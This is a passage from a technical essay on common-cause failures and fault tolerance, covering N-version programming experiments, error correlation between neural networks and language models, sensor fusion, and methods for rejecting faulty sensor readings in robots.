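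Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had. A number related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the maximum for the 16-bit integer in which the program tried to store it, so the program shut down its unit. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

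The inquiry board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the designers had planned mainly for random hardware failures. The backup did not protect against a flaw that both units shared, and adding a third identical unit would not have helped.

### Programs by different authors

One remedy is N-version programming, in which different people write separate programs to the same specification and the programs vote. Engineers were already using two-program versions by the mid-1980s. Knight and Leveson (1986) describe two examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways turned signals red when its two programs disagreed. Both systems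 responded safely to disagreement, but neither was protected if its two programs made the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, evaluate 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set so that a common test would not filter out common faults.

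Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. At least three programs failed on 704 of these inputs, and eight failed on two of them. Programs from different universities also failed together more often than independence predicts. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times, and they had 325 failures in common, compared with about two expected under independence.

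Some of the shared failures came from the same mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by computing the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Two programs with this fault failed on 231 and 37 inputs because the rest of their code differed, but the first failed on all 37 inputs that the second did. Other shared failures came from seemingly unrelated mistakes in different parts of the programs, because some inputs were harder than others. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble.

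A scene can be hard for many perception programs at once, even if different people wrote them. For example, a thin grey bollard against grey paving is difficult for any camera program to detect.

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They objected that classroom programming with only 200 acceptance tests was too casual to represent the method. They also thought a six-page specification for a small program left little room for diversity. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults before acceptance.

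In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The specification in the six-program experiment was 64 pages long partly because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which would make the programs more alike. They also argued that a count of identical faults does not show how often programs fail together, since different faults can cause failures on the same input. This last argument is the most important, because a voter receives the programs' outputs and has no information about their faults.

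Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected that when a majority of versions fail together, they do harm only if they give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson had counted every such case as a system failure, because the system then has no correct result to deliver. Joseph's objection has some force for an agent that can stop safely when it finds no majority answer, but little for an aircraft that has to keep flying.

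A later experiment, led by David Eckhardt of NASA, supports Knight and Leveson's finding. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports results from 20 programs from four universities. The group again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Its members included John Kelly, who had criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment.

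Voting was still well worth having in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed on 0.0007 of inputs on average and a set of three on 0.00004, a 17-fold improvement that corresponds to a *β* of roughly 6% in the beta-factor model. The published failure counts imply that if the programs had failed independently, the rate for a set of three would have been about 0.000001, so an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a failure rate about 40 times too low. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced the rate from 0.006 to 0.0002, a 30-fold improvement.

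The other argument against writing several versions of a program was long the cost. Language models have greatly reduced that cost, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with generating many versions from one specification. How much they gain will depend on whether the models make different mistakes.

### Whether neural networks fail on the same inputs

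Two accurate models agree most of the time even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement is weak evidence of shared errors. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a paper on how vision models group shapes, gives the example of two observers who answer independently and are each right 95% of the time. They are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of items.

Error consistency corrects for this. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, to the record of which items each model gets right:

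$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *p*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *p*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. Independent errors give *κ* = 0, and errors on exactly the same items give *κ* = 1. If the two observers with 95% accuracy were both right or both wrong on 95% of items, *κ* would be 0.045/0.095, or about 0.47, and half of each observer's errors would coincide with the other's.

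*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two models are equally accurate, and one copies a share of the other's answers and otherwise answers independently, then *κ* equals the share copied. It follows that two such models with error rate *p* are both wrong on a fraction *κp* + (1 − *κ*)*p*² of items. When *p* is small, *κ* therefore limits the gain from a second model in nearly the same way as *β* does in the beta-factor model. With *p* = 0.01 and *κ* = 0.3, both models are wrong on about 0.31% of items, 31 times as many as if they were independent.

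The measure can mislead when the models differ in accuracy. Suppose one model is right on 95% of images, another is right on 70%, and the second fails on every image the first gets wrong. The second model is then useless as a backup for the first, yet *κ* is only about 0.22, the highest value possible with those accuracies. A low *κ* is reassuring only if the two models are about equally accurate.

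Error consistency is also hard to measure precisely. Klein and colleagues found in simulations that even 400 trials leave a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per model and an accuracy near 75%, and no higher than 90%. A good obstacle detector should be much more accurate than that. If it is right 99.9% of the time, it makes about one error in 1,000 images, which is far too few to show whether another detector shares its errors.

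The evidence from vision is against independent errors. Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann, who introduced the error consistency measure in 2020, found that image-recognition networks tended to fail on the same images even when their architectures differed. The networks' errors overlap less with people's. On *LAION-C* (2025), a set of distorted images for testing vision models, error consistency between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. Klein and colleagues reanalysed an earlier comparison of 52 models with human observers. They confirmed that people's errors resemble other people's more than they resemble a model's, but most differences between individual models were too small to establish.

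For language models, it also matters whether two wrong answers are the same. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) notes that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and proposes a measure that distinguishes them from identical ones and uses the probabilities that models assign to their answers. The distinction is important for voting because two identical wrong answers win the vote, without the warning that the lack of a majority gives when the answers differ.

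*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong answer as each of three Anthropic Claude models on 46 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Models can favour certain answer positions, so the test compared the observed matches with the number expected by chance from each model's own distribution of wrong answers. GPT-4.1 matched each Claude model's wrong answers more often than chance predicted. The excess was statistically significant for two of the Claude models but not for the third, Claude Opus 4.7, though it and GPT-4.1 both answered incorrectly on only 12 questions. All four models got six questions wrong in common.

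In a larger comparison, *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found 282 items that both GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 got wrong. On 159 of them, both models gave their wrong answers consistently across variations of the item. Consistency was still a useful signal, since inconsistent answers had about eight times the odds of being wrong. The count of shared errors is weaker evidence of dependence than the 46-question test, because independent models would also share some errors by chance.

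In all these comparisons, the models received the same inputs. A camera network and a lidar network receive different inputs, which removes one reason for shared errors. But they may still have been trained on the same roads, with labels from the same people. If neither network's training data included an overturned lorry, both may fail to recognise one.

### Faults that get past sensor fusion

The sensors themselves can also share causes of failure. The taxonomy by Possenti and colleagues, which groups faults by origin, helps identify these causes. The table rearranges some of the taxonomy's entries to show how one cause can affect cameras, lidars and radars.

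| Cause | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Loses contrast | Loses range and returns fewer points | Largely unaffected |
| Dirt or ice on the sensor | Loses part of the view | Loses part of the light path | Sends a weaker signal |
| Heat | Focus or zoom can jam | Calibration drifts | Calibration drifts |
| Low sun | Suffers glare | Largely unaffected | Unaffected |

A radar is a good partner for a camera in fog or low sun. Heat and dirt can degrade all three sensors.

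Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. Many fusion programs give a degraded sensor less weight. Possenti and colleagues observe that this hides the degradation without identifying the sensor or the fault, so separate methods are needed to find the faulty channel. Without them, a robot could run for weeks on two good sensors out of three, and its operator would not know that one more failure would leave it without a majority of working sensors.

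Some faults are harder for fusion to handle, such as those in a sensor's internal software, which processes the data before any program recognises objects or combines readings. If this software puts a current time stamp on an old frame, the fusion program treats the frame as current and does not reduce its weight. A fault in a clock that all the sensors share is worse, because every reading gets the wrong time and the readings still agree.

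Miscalibration causes a different problem, because a fusion program needs each sensor's correct position and orientation. If the delivery robot's lidar is askew, it places the bollard too far to the left, while the camera places it correctly. The program may report two bollards, or one bollard between the two positions. If both sensors are mounted on the same bent bracket, they can give the same wrong position.

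Correlated degradation, in which several sensors get worse together, removes the healthy readings that fusion needs. Some diagnostic methods also depend on one sensor staying healthy. Possenti and colleagues cite a method that uses the radar as a fault-free reference to find faults in cameras and lidars. This method would be unreliable in conditions that also degrade the radar. They use the term "synergistic" for faults that arise from several causes acting at once, and found no earlier systematic catalogue of them.

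Their open-source toolkit lets engineers study such cases by fault injection, which means deliberately adding faults to recorded data. It has 41 routines for cameras, 27 for lidars and 26 for radars, with four levels of severity. It can add faults in bursts and labels every affected frame. Possenti and colleagues demonstrated it on Boreas, a collection of driving recordings, with examples of degraded images and scans. Engineers can use this kind of toolkit to find which combinations of faults defeat a particular fusion program, but they can't use it to measure how often those combinations occur on the road, which they would need to know to estimate *β*.

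### Validating sensors one at a time

The most ambitious use of independence is in testing. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that it can reduce the testing needed to validate a self-driving car's sensing by a factor of thousands. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

Human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and one proposal is that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. A sensing system would then have to cause less than one fatal accident per billion hours. Testing this directly would take on the order of a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, which is about as far as 3.3 million American drivers travel in a year.

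Their alternative is to build three sensing subsystems, each with a different technology and a separate engineering effort, and to let them vote on whether a situation is dangerous. They distinguish a miss, in which the system treats a dangerous situation as safe, from a ghost, in which it treats a safe situation as dangerous. They do not require perfect independence. For two subsystems with errors *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, they assume only that

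$$P(r_1 \text{ and } r_2) \le c\,P(r_1)\,P(r_2)$$

where *c* is a constant. Independent errors satisfy this with *c* = 1, while *c* = 100 allows two subsystems to fail together a hundred times as often as chance would predict.

If each subsystem misses with probability at most *p*, both members of any given pair miss with probability at most *cp*². There are three pairs, so the majority misses with probability at most 3*cp*². The same bound holds for ghosts, so the total probability of error is at most 6*cp*². With *c* = 1, a total of one in a billion requires *p* to be about one in 77,000. Engineers can then test each subsystem separately on roughly 100,000 hours of driving instead of a billion. They can also record the driving once and replay it after each change to the sensing software.

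The argument does not depend on the exact number of hours. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below one in 77,000 hours, engineers need about 230,000 error-free hours, still far fewer than a billion. The argument also holds under moderate dependence, because the required hours grow only with the square root of *c*, rising tenfold at *c* = 100.

The weak point is the assumption that *c* stays small. If a fixed share *β* of each subsystem's misses has a common cause, two subsystems miss together with probability at least *βp*, so *c* is at least about *β*/*p* and grows as the subsystems improve. If *β* is a tenth and *p* is one in 77,000, *c* is about 7,700, and all three subsystems would miss together about once in 775,000 hours, more than a thousand times the target rate. To meet the target, each subsystem would need a miss rate of about one in 100 million hours, and most of the reduction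 in test driving would be lost.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that bad weather affects cameras more than radars, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radars but are unlikely to affect cameras. They concede that fog affects both cameras and lidars, but expect it to make cameras miss objects and lidars detect objects that aren't there, so that the two would rarely make the same kind of error. This is only partly right, because fog also reduces a lidar's range and the number of points it returns, as Possenti and colleagues note in their taxonomy, so both sensors can miss the same distant car. Slowing down in fog, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect their system to do, would reduce the danger but would not make the errors independent.

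Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, accounted for dependence in a similar voting scheme and concluded that testing is feasible if the dependence is weak. They also noted that a single sensor's errors cluster in time. A low sun or a gust of rain can cause errors in many measurements in a row, and the weather changes the error rate over minutes or hours. Many hours of testing in sunshine are therefore poor evidence of how a sensor will perform in fog.

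The scheme of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues requires the subsystems' errors to be only very weakly dependent. If each subsystem misses once in 77,000 hours, chance coincidences alone would make the majority miss about once in two billion hours. For shared causes to add no more than this, they can cause only about one in 26,000 of a subsystem's misses. Observing 26,000 misses would take two billion hours, so confirming independence by driving takes at least as long as the direct test that assuming independence was meant to avoid.

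In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli had similarly argued that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require. They also argued that subjective arguments are too weak to justify adopting independence as an axiom.

Testing subsystems separately can still show that each is good enough to contribute to the vote. Showing that they fail independently requires other evidence, such as an analysis of what they share and tests in the conditions most likely to affect them together. Knight and Leveson recommended something similar for software, noting that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make designs fail differently.

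## Combining overlapping measurements and rejecting faulty ones

Channels that fail at different times are useful only if the robot's software can combine their readings into one good estimate. Averaging works well against ordinary noise, but a single faulty reading can ruin the average. Most systems therefore average only the readings that seem correct, which requires a way to detect the faulty ones.

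### Weighting readings by their accuracy

Suppose that the delivery robot has stopped at a kerb and a van stands ahead of it. The camera gives a distance of 20 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the lidar gives 22 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The software gives the camera's reading a weight *w* and the lidar's reading a weight 1 − *w*. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard deviation) is

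$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{x}) = w^2\sigma_c^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_l^2$$

where *σ<sub>c</sub>* and *σ<sub>l</sub>* are the standard deviations of the camera and the lidar. The variance is smallest where its derivative, 2*wσ<sub>c</sub>*² − 2(1 − *w*)*σ<sub>l</sub>*², equals zero, which gives

$$w = \frac{1/\sigma_c^2}{1/\sigma_c^2 + 1/\sigma_l^2}$$

Each sensor's weight is therefore proportional to the inverse of its variance. The inverses are 1/4 for the camera and 1 for the lidar, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the estimate is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 22 = 21.6 metres. The inverse of the estimate's variance is the sum of the two sensors' inverses, 1.25, so the estimate has a variance of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.89 metres. That is slightly better than the lidar's 1 metre, even though the camera is only half as accurate as the lidar.

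If we add a radar that is stuck at 5 metres and has a standard deviation of 1 metre according to its data sheet, the inverse variances sum to 2.25. The estimate becomes (20/4 + 22 + 5)/2.25, or about 14.2 metres, which is not close to any sensor's reading. The calculated standard deviation still falls to 0.67 metres, because the formula uses only the stated accuracies, not how far apart the readings are. Any extra reading therefore makes the result look more certain, even if that reading is badly wrong.

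Correlated errors cause a less visible version of this problem. If the camera and lidar errors have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate of 21.6 metres has a true standard deviation of 1.06 metres, which is worse than the lidar alone, while the formula still gives 0.89. When the correlation is unknown, Gammelli and colleagues recommend a method called covariance intersection, which never overstates the certainty of the result. For a single distance, it keeps the more accurate sensor's reading. It is more useful when a robot estimates several quantities at once and each sensor is better at some of them, as when a radar measures range well and a camera measures direction well.

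### Medians, votes and intervals

The simplest protection against the stuck radar is to take the median, the middle one of the three readings, which is 20 metres. It would stay at 20 however low the radar read. A median of three readings tolerates one arbitrary fault, and a median of five tolerates two. When no sensor is faulty, the median is less accurate than the average. With three equally good sensors, its standard deviation is about 16% larger. The median also ignores differences in accuracy between sensors, and here it is the camera's reading rather than the more accurate one from the lidar.

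A vote can avoid this loss by finding the readings that agree and averaging only those. Since two working sensors rarely give exactly the same distance, the software needs a tolerance, such as three times the expected standard deviation of their difference. For the camera and the lidar, that standard deviation is √5, or 2.2 metres, so a gap of 2 metres is within tolerance. The radar is 17 metres from the lidar, which is 12 times the standard deviation expected for that pair. Leaving out the radar and taking a weighted average of the other two restores the estimate of 21.6 metres.

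However, agreement within a tolerance can be ambiguous. If three sensors with standard deviations of 1 metre read 18, 21 and 24 metres, the middle reading agrees with both of the others, but the outer two do not agree with each other. The designer has to decide in advance what the robot should do in that case.

The computer scientist Keith Marzullo published a method in 1990 for combining sensor measurements when some may be faulty. Each sensor reports an interval that should contain the true value, and the designer sets *f*, the largest number of sensors that may be faulty. With *n* sensors, at least *n* − *f* of the intervals must contain the true value. The method finds every point that lies in at least *n* − *f* intervals and returns the range from the lowest such point to the highest.

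With intervals of two standard deviations on either side, the camera reports 16 to 24 metres, the lidar 20 to 24 and the radar 3 to 7. The result depends on *f*:

- If *f* = 0, the true value must lie in all three intervals. No point does, so at least one sensor is faulty.
- If *f* = 1, it must lie in at least two, which gives 20 to 24 metres.
- If *f* = 2, one interval is enough, and the result stretches from 3 to 24 metres.

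Marzullo showed that the result is never wider than the widest interval as long as fewer than half of the sensors are faulty. If fewer than a third are faulty, it is no wider than the widest interval from a sound sensor. Once half or more may be faulty, its width has no limit. A small fault can widen the result more than a large one. If the radar's interval were 16 to 20 metres instead of 3 to 7, it would overlap the camera's, and the result for *f* = 1 would widen to 16 to 24 metres. The method also relies on a sound sensor's interval always containing the true value, but an interval of two standard deviations misses it about 5% of the time.

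Another approach reduces the influence of readings far from the others without excluding them. A weighted average minimises the sum of squared errors, so a reading that is far off has a very large effect on the result. For map-building, Gammelli and colleagues describe robust losses, which grow more slowly than the square when the error is large. With the Huber loss, which grows linearly beyond a set point (here two standard deviations), the estimate for the van is 20 metres. The Tukey loss stops growing when the error is large enough, so the radar has no influence and the estimate is about 21.6 metres. But if the Tukey calculation starts from an estimate near 5 metres, it stays there and treats the camera and the lidar as the outliers.

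### Testing each reading against a prediction

A robot can also compare a new reading with an estimate based on its recent past. The standard tool for this is the Kalman filter, which alternates between prediction and update. In the prediction step, it moves the last estimate according to the robot's motion and increases the variance, because the robot never knows its motion exactly. In the update step, it treats the prediction as one more measurement and averages it with the new reading, weighting each by its inverse variance.

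Before the update, the filter can test whether the reading is plausible. If the prediction is *x̄* with variance *P*, and the reading is *z* with variance *R*, the score is

$$d = \frac{(z-\bar{x})^2}{P+R}$$

The denominator is the variance the discrepancy should have if the sensor is working and the filter's model is correct. Under those conditions, and with normally distributed noise, a reading of a single quantity scores above 3.84 only 5% of the time. If the filter predicts 21.6 metres with a variance of 0.8, the stuck radar scores (5 − 21.6)²/(0.8 + 1), or about 153. The filter discards the reading and keeps its estimate of 21.6 metres.

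A threshold of 3.84 also discards one sound reading in twenty, so many designers choose a higher one. *FusionCore* (2026), which describes a filter for combining GPS, wheel encoders, motion sensors and camera-based positioning, sets most of its thresholds so that a sound reading fails only once in a thousand times. For a GPS position in three dimensions, that threshold is 16.27. A false jump of 500 metres was easy to reject, scoring 60,505 and leaving the estimate unchanged. But the score grows with the square of the error, so the same test under the same conditions would accept jumps of up to about 8 metres, enough to put a delivery robot on the wrong side of a street.

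The table compares the methods in two cases. In the first, only the radar has failed. In the second, the lidar has also failed and reads 6 metres. The Kalman filter starts from an estimate of 21.6 metres made before either fault.

| Method | Camera 20 m, lidar 22 m, radar 5 m | Camera 20 m, lidar 6 m, radar 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 14.2 m | 7.1 m |
| Median | 20 m | 6 m |
| Intervals, one fault allowed | 20 to 24 m | 4 to 7 m |
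| Kalman filter with test | 21.6 m | 21.3 m |

When two of the three sensors are wrong in similar ways, the median and the interval method both give results that match the faulty readings. The interval method's result is even narrower than before, so the robot has no sign that anything is wrong. Shared causes of failure make such cases far more common than they would be if the sensors failed independently. The Kalman filter rejects both bad readings because its prediction is based on readings taken when the sensors still worked.

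That reliance on the past becomes a weakness when a fault grows slowly. Suppose the robot stands 20 metres from the van and is using only its lidar, which takes ten readings a second. The lidar is drifting, so each reading overstates the distance by 5 centimetres more than the last. A typical filter might move its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new reading. The estimate then follows the drift, and the average discrepancy between the estimate and a new reading never exceeds 25 centimetres. This adds about 0.05 to a score that averages 1 for sound readings. After 30 seconds the lidar is wrong by 15 metres and the estimate by nearly as much. A sudden error of 15 metres would have scored 180. If the camera then comes back into use and correctly gives 20 metres, its reading scores about 50 and the filter rejects it.

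Gammelli and colleagues suggest tracking a running average of each sensor's score to detect slow degradation. In this example, the average would need more than 3,000 readings, or over five minutes, to stand out clearly from noise. Averaging the discrepancies themselves, with their signs, would take only about 80 readings, because averaging cancels the noise but not the drift. The lidar would drift by 4 metres in that time.

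A filter can also go wrong at the start if the first reading it accepts comes from the stuck radar. It then predicts 5 metres, and the camera and lidar readings both fail the test. Requiring several sensors to agree before the filter starts would prevent this.

A frozen reading passes the test easily if the robot expects nothing to change. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) adds a rule for teams of robots. If the estimated rate of progress stays below a set level for several consecutive samples, the software flags the data stream as stalled, even when every reading passes. It also stops declaring new faults when the filter's uncertainty is too large. The test is then unlikely to detect a fault, because a large *P* gives almost any reading a low score.

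A poor score can also be handled without rejecting the measurement. Gammelli and colleagues propose increasing the variance that the filter assigns to a camera in heavy rain. Raising the camera's standard deviation from 2 to 6 metres would cut its weight against the lidar from 20% to under 3%, and the weight can recover when the rain stops. For a steady bias, they recommend having the filter estimate the bias as well. This works only if something else determines the true distance, since a lidar alone cannot distinguish a van at 22 metres from a van at 20 metres measured with a 2-metre bias.

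Some readings fail only because they arrive late. The filter can keep about a second of history, insert a late reading at the time the sensor took it, and recalculate everything since.

### How people combine sight and touch

People have a similar weighting problem when they look at an object while holding it. According to Ernst (2006), redundant senses are useful because one can replace another and because two together can be more reliable than either alone. In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people achieve this added reliability by weighting each sense by its inverse variance.

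Four people judged which of two simulated ridges, presented one after the other, was taller. The ridges were about 55 millimetres high. The participants saw them as three-dimensional images and felt them through devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger. Ernst and Banks could make the image less reliable by adding random noise to its depth.

The researchers first measured each sense separately. By touch alone, people could detect a height difference of about 8.5%. By sight alone, they could detect 4% when the image was clear but only 20% when it was noisiest. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviation of each sense, so they predict that when people use both senses, sight should have a weight of about 0.82 for the clear image and 0.15 for the noisiest one.

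In the main experiment, the seen and felt heights of one ridge differed by up to 6 millimetres. Ernst and Banks measured how much each sense influenced people's judgement by finding the height at which a ridge whose seen and felt heights matched seemed equal to it. People gave sight less weight as the noise increased, and the weights were close to the predicted values. They also detected smaller differences with both senses than with either one alone, about as well as the formula predicts. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so they must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each ridge was present.

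This is good evidence that people can weight their senses by reliability, but it provides little evidence of how they reject a faulty one. The two heights never differed by more than 11%, and no participant noticed a conflict. Ernst and Banks suggested that people might disregard one sense if the discrepancy were larger, but did not test this.

Later work extended and qualified the result. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* reports that people also adjust the weights when a hand tool changes the sensitivity of touch. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) pointed out that the nearly optimal results came from visual and touch signals in the same place. Kirsch and Kunde (2019), in *Multisensory integration in virtual interactions with distant objects*, had people enclose an object on a display with hand-controlled cursors. The results matched the theory's predictions in direction,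 but the bias and variability differed systematically from them in size.

Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002), in *Combining Sensory Information*, found that fusing estimates is mandatory within a sense but not between senses. The difference matters for detecting faults, because a perceiver that keeps only the combined estimate can no longer compare the original ones. A robot's software should therefore keep the individual readings after combining them.

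### Networks that learn how to combine sensors

Many robots now combine sensor data inside a neural network, which has no explicit formula for weighting each sensor. The network turns each sensor's data into features, which are lists of numbers that describe each part of the scene, and merges them before it identifies any objects. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) describes a recurring failure in which such a network, when one of its sensors is corrupted, does worse than a network that uses only one working sensor.

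A broken camera can still affect the network's output, because even a black image produces features that the network merges with the lidar's. The later layers were trained with two useful inputs, so the mixture can cause errors. A network trained on lidar alone avoids this problem because its layers are suited to that input and receive no misleading camera features.

Mohan, Drews and colleagues (2026), in *UP-Fuse*, tried to prevent this by having the network estimate how reliable the camera's features are. During training, they made a corrupted copy of each image, for example by adding fog, changing the brightness or blacking it out. They passed both versions through the same image encoder and measured the distance *D* between the resulting features at each location. A second, small network learned to predict *D* from the corrupted features alone, since a robot on the road has no clean copy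 to compare with. The system multiplies the camera's features by *e*<sup>−*D*</sup>, using the predicted *D*, before merging them, so they keep about 90% of their strength when *D* is 0.1 and about 5% when it is 3.

Mohan and colleagues tested the system on Panoptic nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes recorded with cameras and lidar. The task was to label every lidar point with the object or surface it belongs to. The score, panoptic quality, runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many things a network recognises and how accurately it outlines them. To simulate a complete camera failure, they removed the camera's input during the test. They had trained all the fusion networks with occasional blacked-out images.

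| Network | Trained on lidar alone | Both sensors working | Camera removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 |

In his research statement, Mohan summarises this as a drop of 1.2 points under sensor failure, against about 5 for IAL. Both figures compare the network without its camera to its own lidar-only version (74.9 to 73.7 for UP-Fuse, and 77.0 to 72.4 for IAL), so they measure the harm done by the useless camera input. The total performance lost when the camera fails is 7.0 points for UP-Fuse and 7.7 for IAL, a much smaller gap between the two.

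A simpler alternative is to keep IAL's lidar-only version as a backup and switch to it when the camera fails. This version scores 77.0 in the table, 3.3 points more than UP-Fuse without its camera, so a vehicle with this backup would do better after a camera failure than one relying on any of the fusion networks. The vehicle would need more computing power and a dependable way of detecting the failure, and the backup would be less useful when only part of the image is bad.

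Estimating reliability also helped with partial faults. When Mohan and colleagues rotated the camera's assumed orientation relative to the lidar by up to 5 degrees, UP-Fuse lost up to 4.4 points and IAL up to 8.3. They also trained the networks on daytime scenes and tested them on 15 night scenes. UP-Fuse scored 0.1 points more than its lidar-only version, while the other three scored between 2.1 and 3.1 points less than theirs. However, this protects against camera faults but not severe lidar faults, which UP-Fuse does not model. Because UP-Fuse uses lidar distances to match the camera's features to the scene, a bad lidar would also spoil its use of a good camera.

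### Keeping, excluding or repairing a reading

Reducing a faulty sensor's weight wastes any useful information still in its data. For example, a thermal camera that has shifted in its mount shows a pedestrian clearly but in the wrong place. In *ReSUL*, Wang and Qin (2026) built a system that decides whether to keep, exclude or repair a sensor's data for each region of a scene.

The system makes five predictions of what each pixel shows. A network trained on clean images makes the reference prediction. A second network, trained on both clean and faulty images, makes four alternatives: one using both the ordinary and the thermal camera, one using only the ordinary camera, one using only the thermal camera, and one using a thermal image that another program has realigned. A small network called a router then estimates how much each alternative would reduce the error in each region compared with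 the reference. Error is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The final result is a weighted mixture of the predictions, in which an expected error reduction of 0.05 gives an alternative about seven times the weight of the reference.

Wang and Qin tested the system on MFNet, a set of street scenes with ordinary and thermal images, under clean conditions and ten artificial disturbances. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each category, where 100% is perfect. The system scored highest in ten of the eleven conditions. In the severe displacement test, which moved the thermal image by 16% of its width and 8% of its height, it scored 54.58%, against 47.38% for the best competing method and 37.81% for the reference network. On clean images it scored 57.38%, almost the same as the reference network.

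Most of the gain under displacement came from realigning the image. In one set of runs, the prediction from the realigned image alone scored 54.45%, and the full system scored 54.80%. Part of ReSUL's lead is probably due to training, because one of its networks had trained on displaced images while the competing methods used their own training recipes. The router identified only 30% of the regions in which excluding the ordinary camera would have helped. All the disturbances were synthetic, and Wang and Qin propose testing the system on recorded sensor faults next.

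### Moving to find out what is wrong

All these methods use whatever readings the sensors provide, but a robot can also move in a way that makes a fault easier to identify, which is especially useful when it has no second sensor for comparison. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* cites the Japanese lunar lander Resilience, which made a hard landing in June 2025 after its laser range finder began giving wrong altitudes in the last few kilometres of its descent.

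The 2025 framework starts with a list of possible faults. For each one, it predicts the results of a set of reliability tests if that fault were present and the robot made a particular movement. One test counts the distinctive points the software finds in an image. The robot then makes a movement, compares the actual results with the predictions and updates the probability of each fault using Bayes' rule.

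Suppose the delivery robot's camera software suddenly finds very few distinctive points. Either the lens is dirty or the robot is facing a blank wall, and both seem equally likely. If the robot stays where it is, another low count is likely either way, so a second image wouldn't help tell the two apart. If it turns towards a brick house front, a dirty lens would still give a low count 80% of the time, but a clean one would do so only 5% of the time. A low count after the turn therefore raises the probability of a dirty lens from 50% to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05), or 94%.

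To find the best movement, the framework calculates how strongly the predicted test results differ. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. For each fault *i* and movement *u*, it adds two terms:

$$\mathrm{EI}(u \mid i) = D_{\text{detect}}^{\,i}(u) + D_{\text{isolate}}^{\,i}(u)$$

The first term compares the results expected under fault *i* with those expected from a healthy system, and the second compares them with the results expected under every other fault. In the example, the divergence between a dirty lens and a blank wall is zero if the robot stays still and about 1.9 if it turns. The framework averages these values over the faults, giving more weight to more likely faults, and subtracts a penalty for straying too far from the planned path. It then searches for the sequence of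 movements with the highest total.

The test simulated a spacecraft with a single camera near an asteroid modelled on Apophis. The possible faults were a disturbance that set the camera spinning, a broken lens, and lighting so harsh that much of the surface became invisible. The framework used six reliability tests and based its predictions on 30 simulated cases of each fault. Every method, including simple fixed thresholds, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the method that chose its movements identified mild ones. Random movements did worse, so the benefit came from choosing informative movements, not just from moving.

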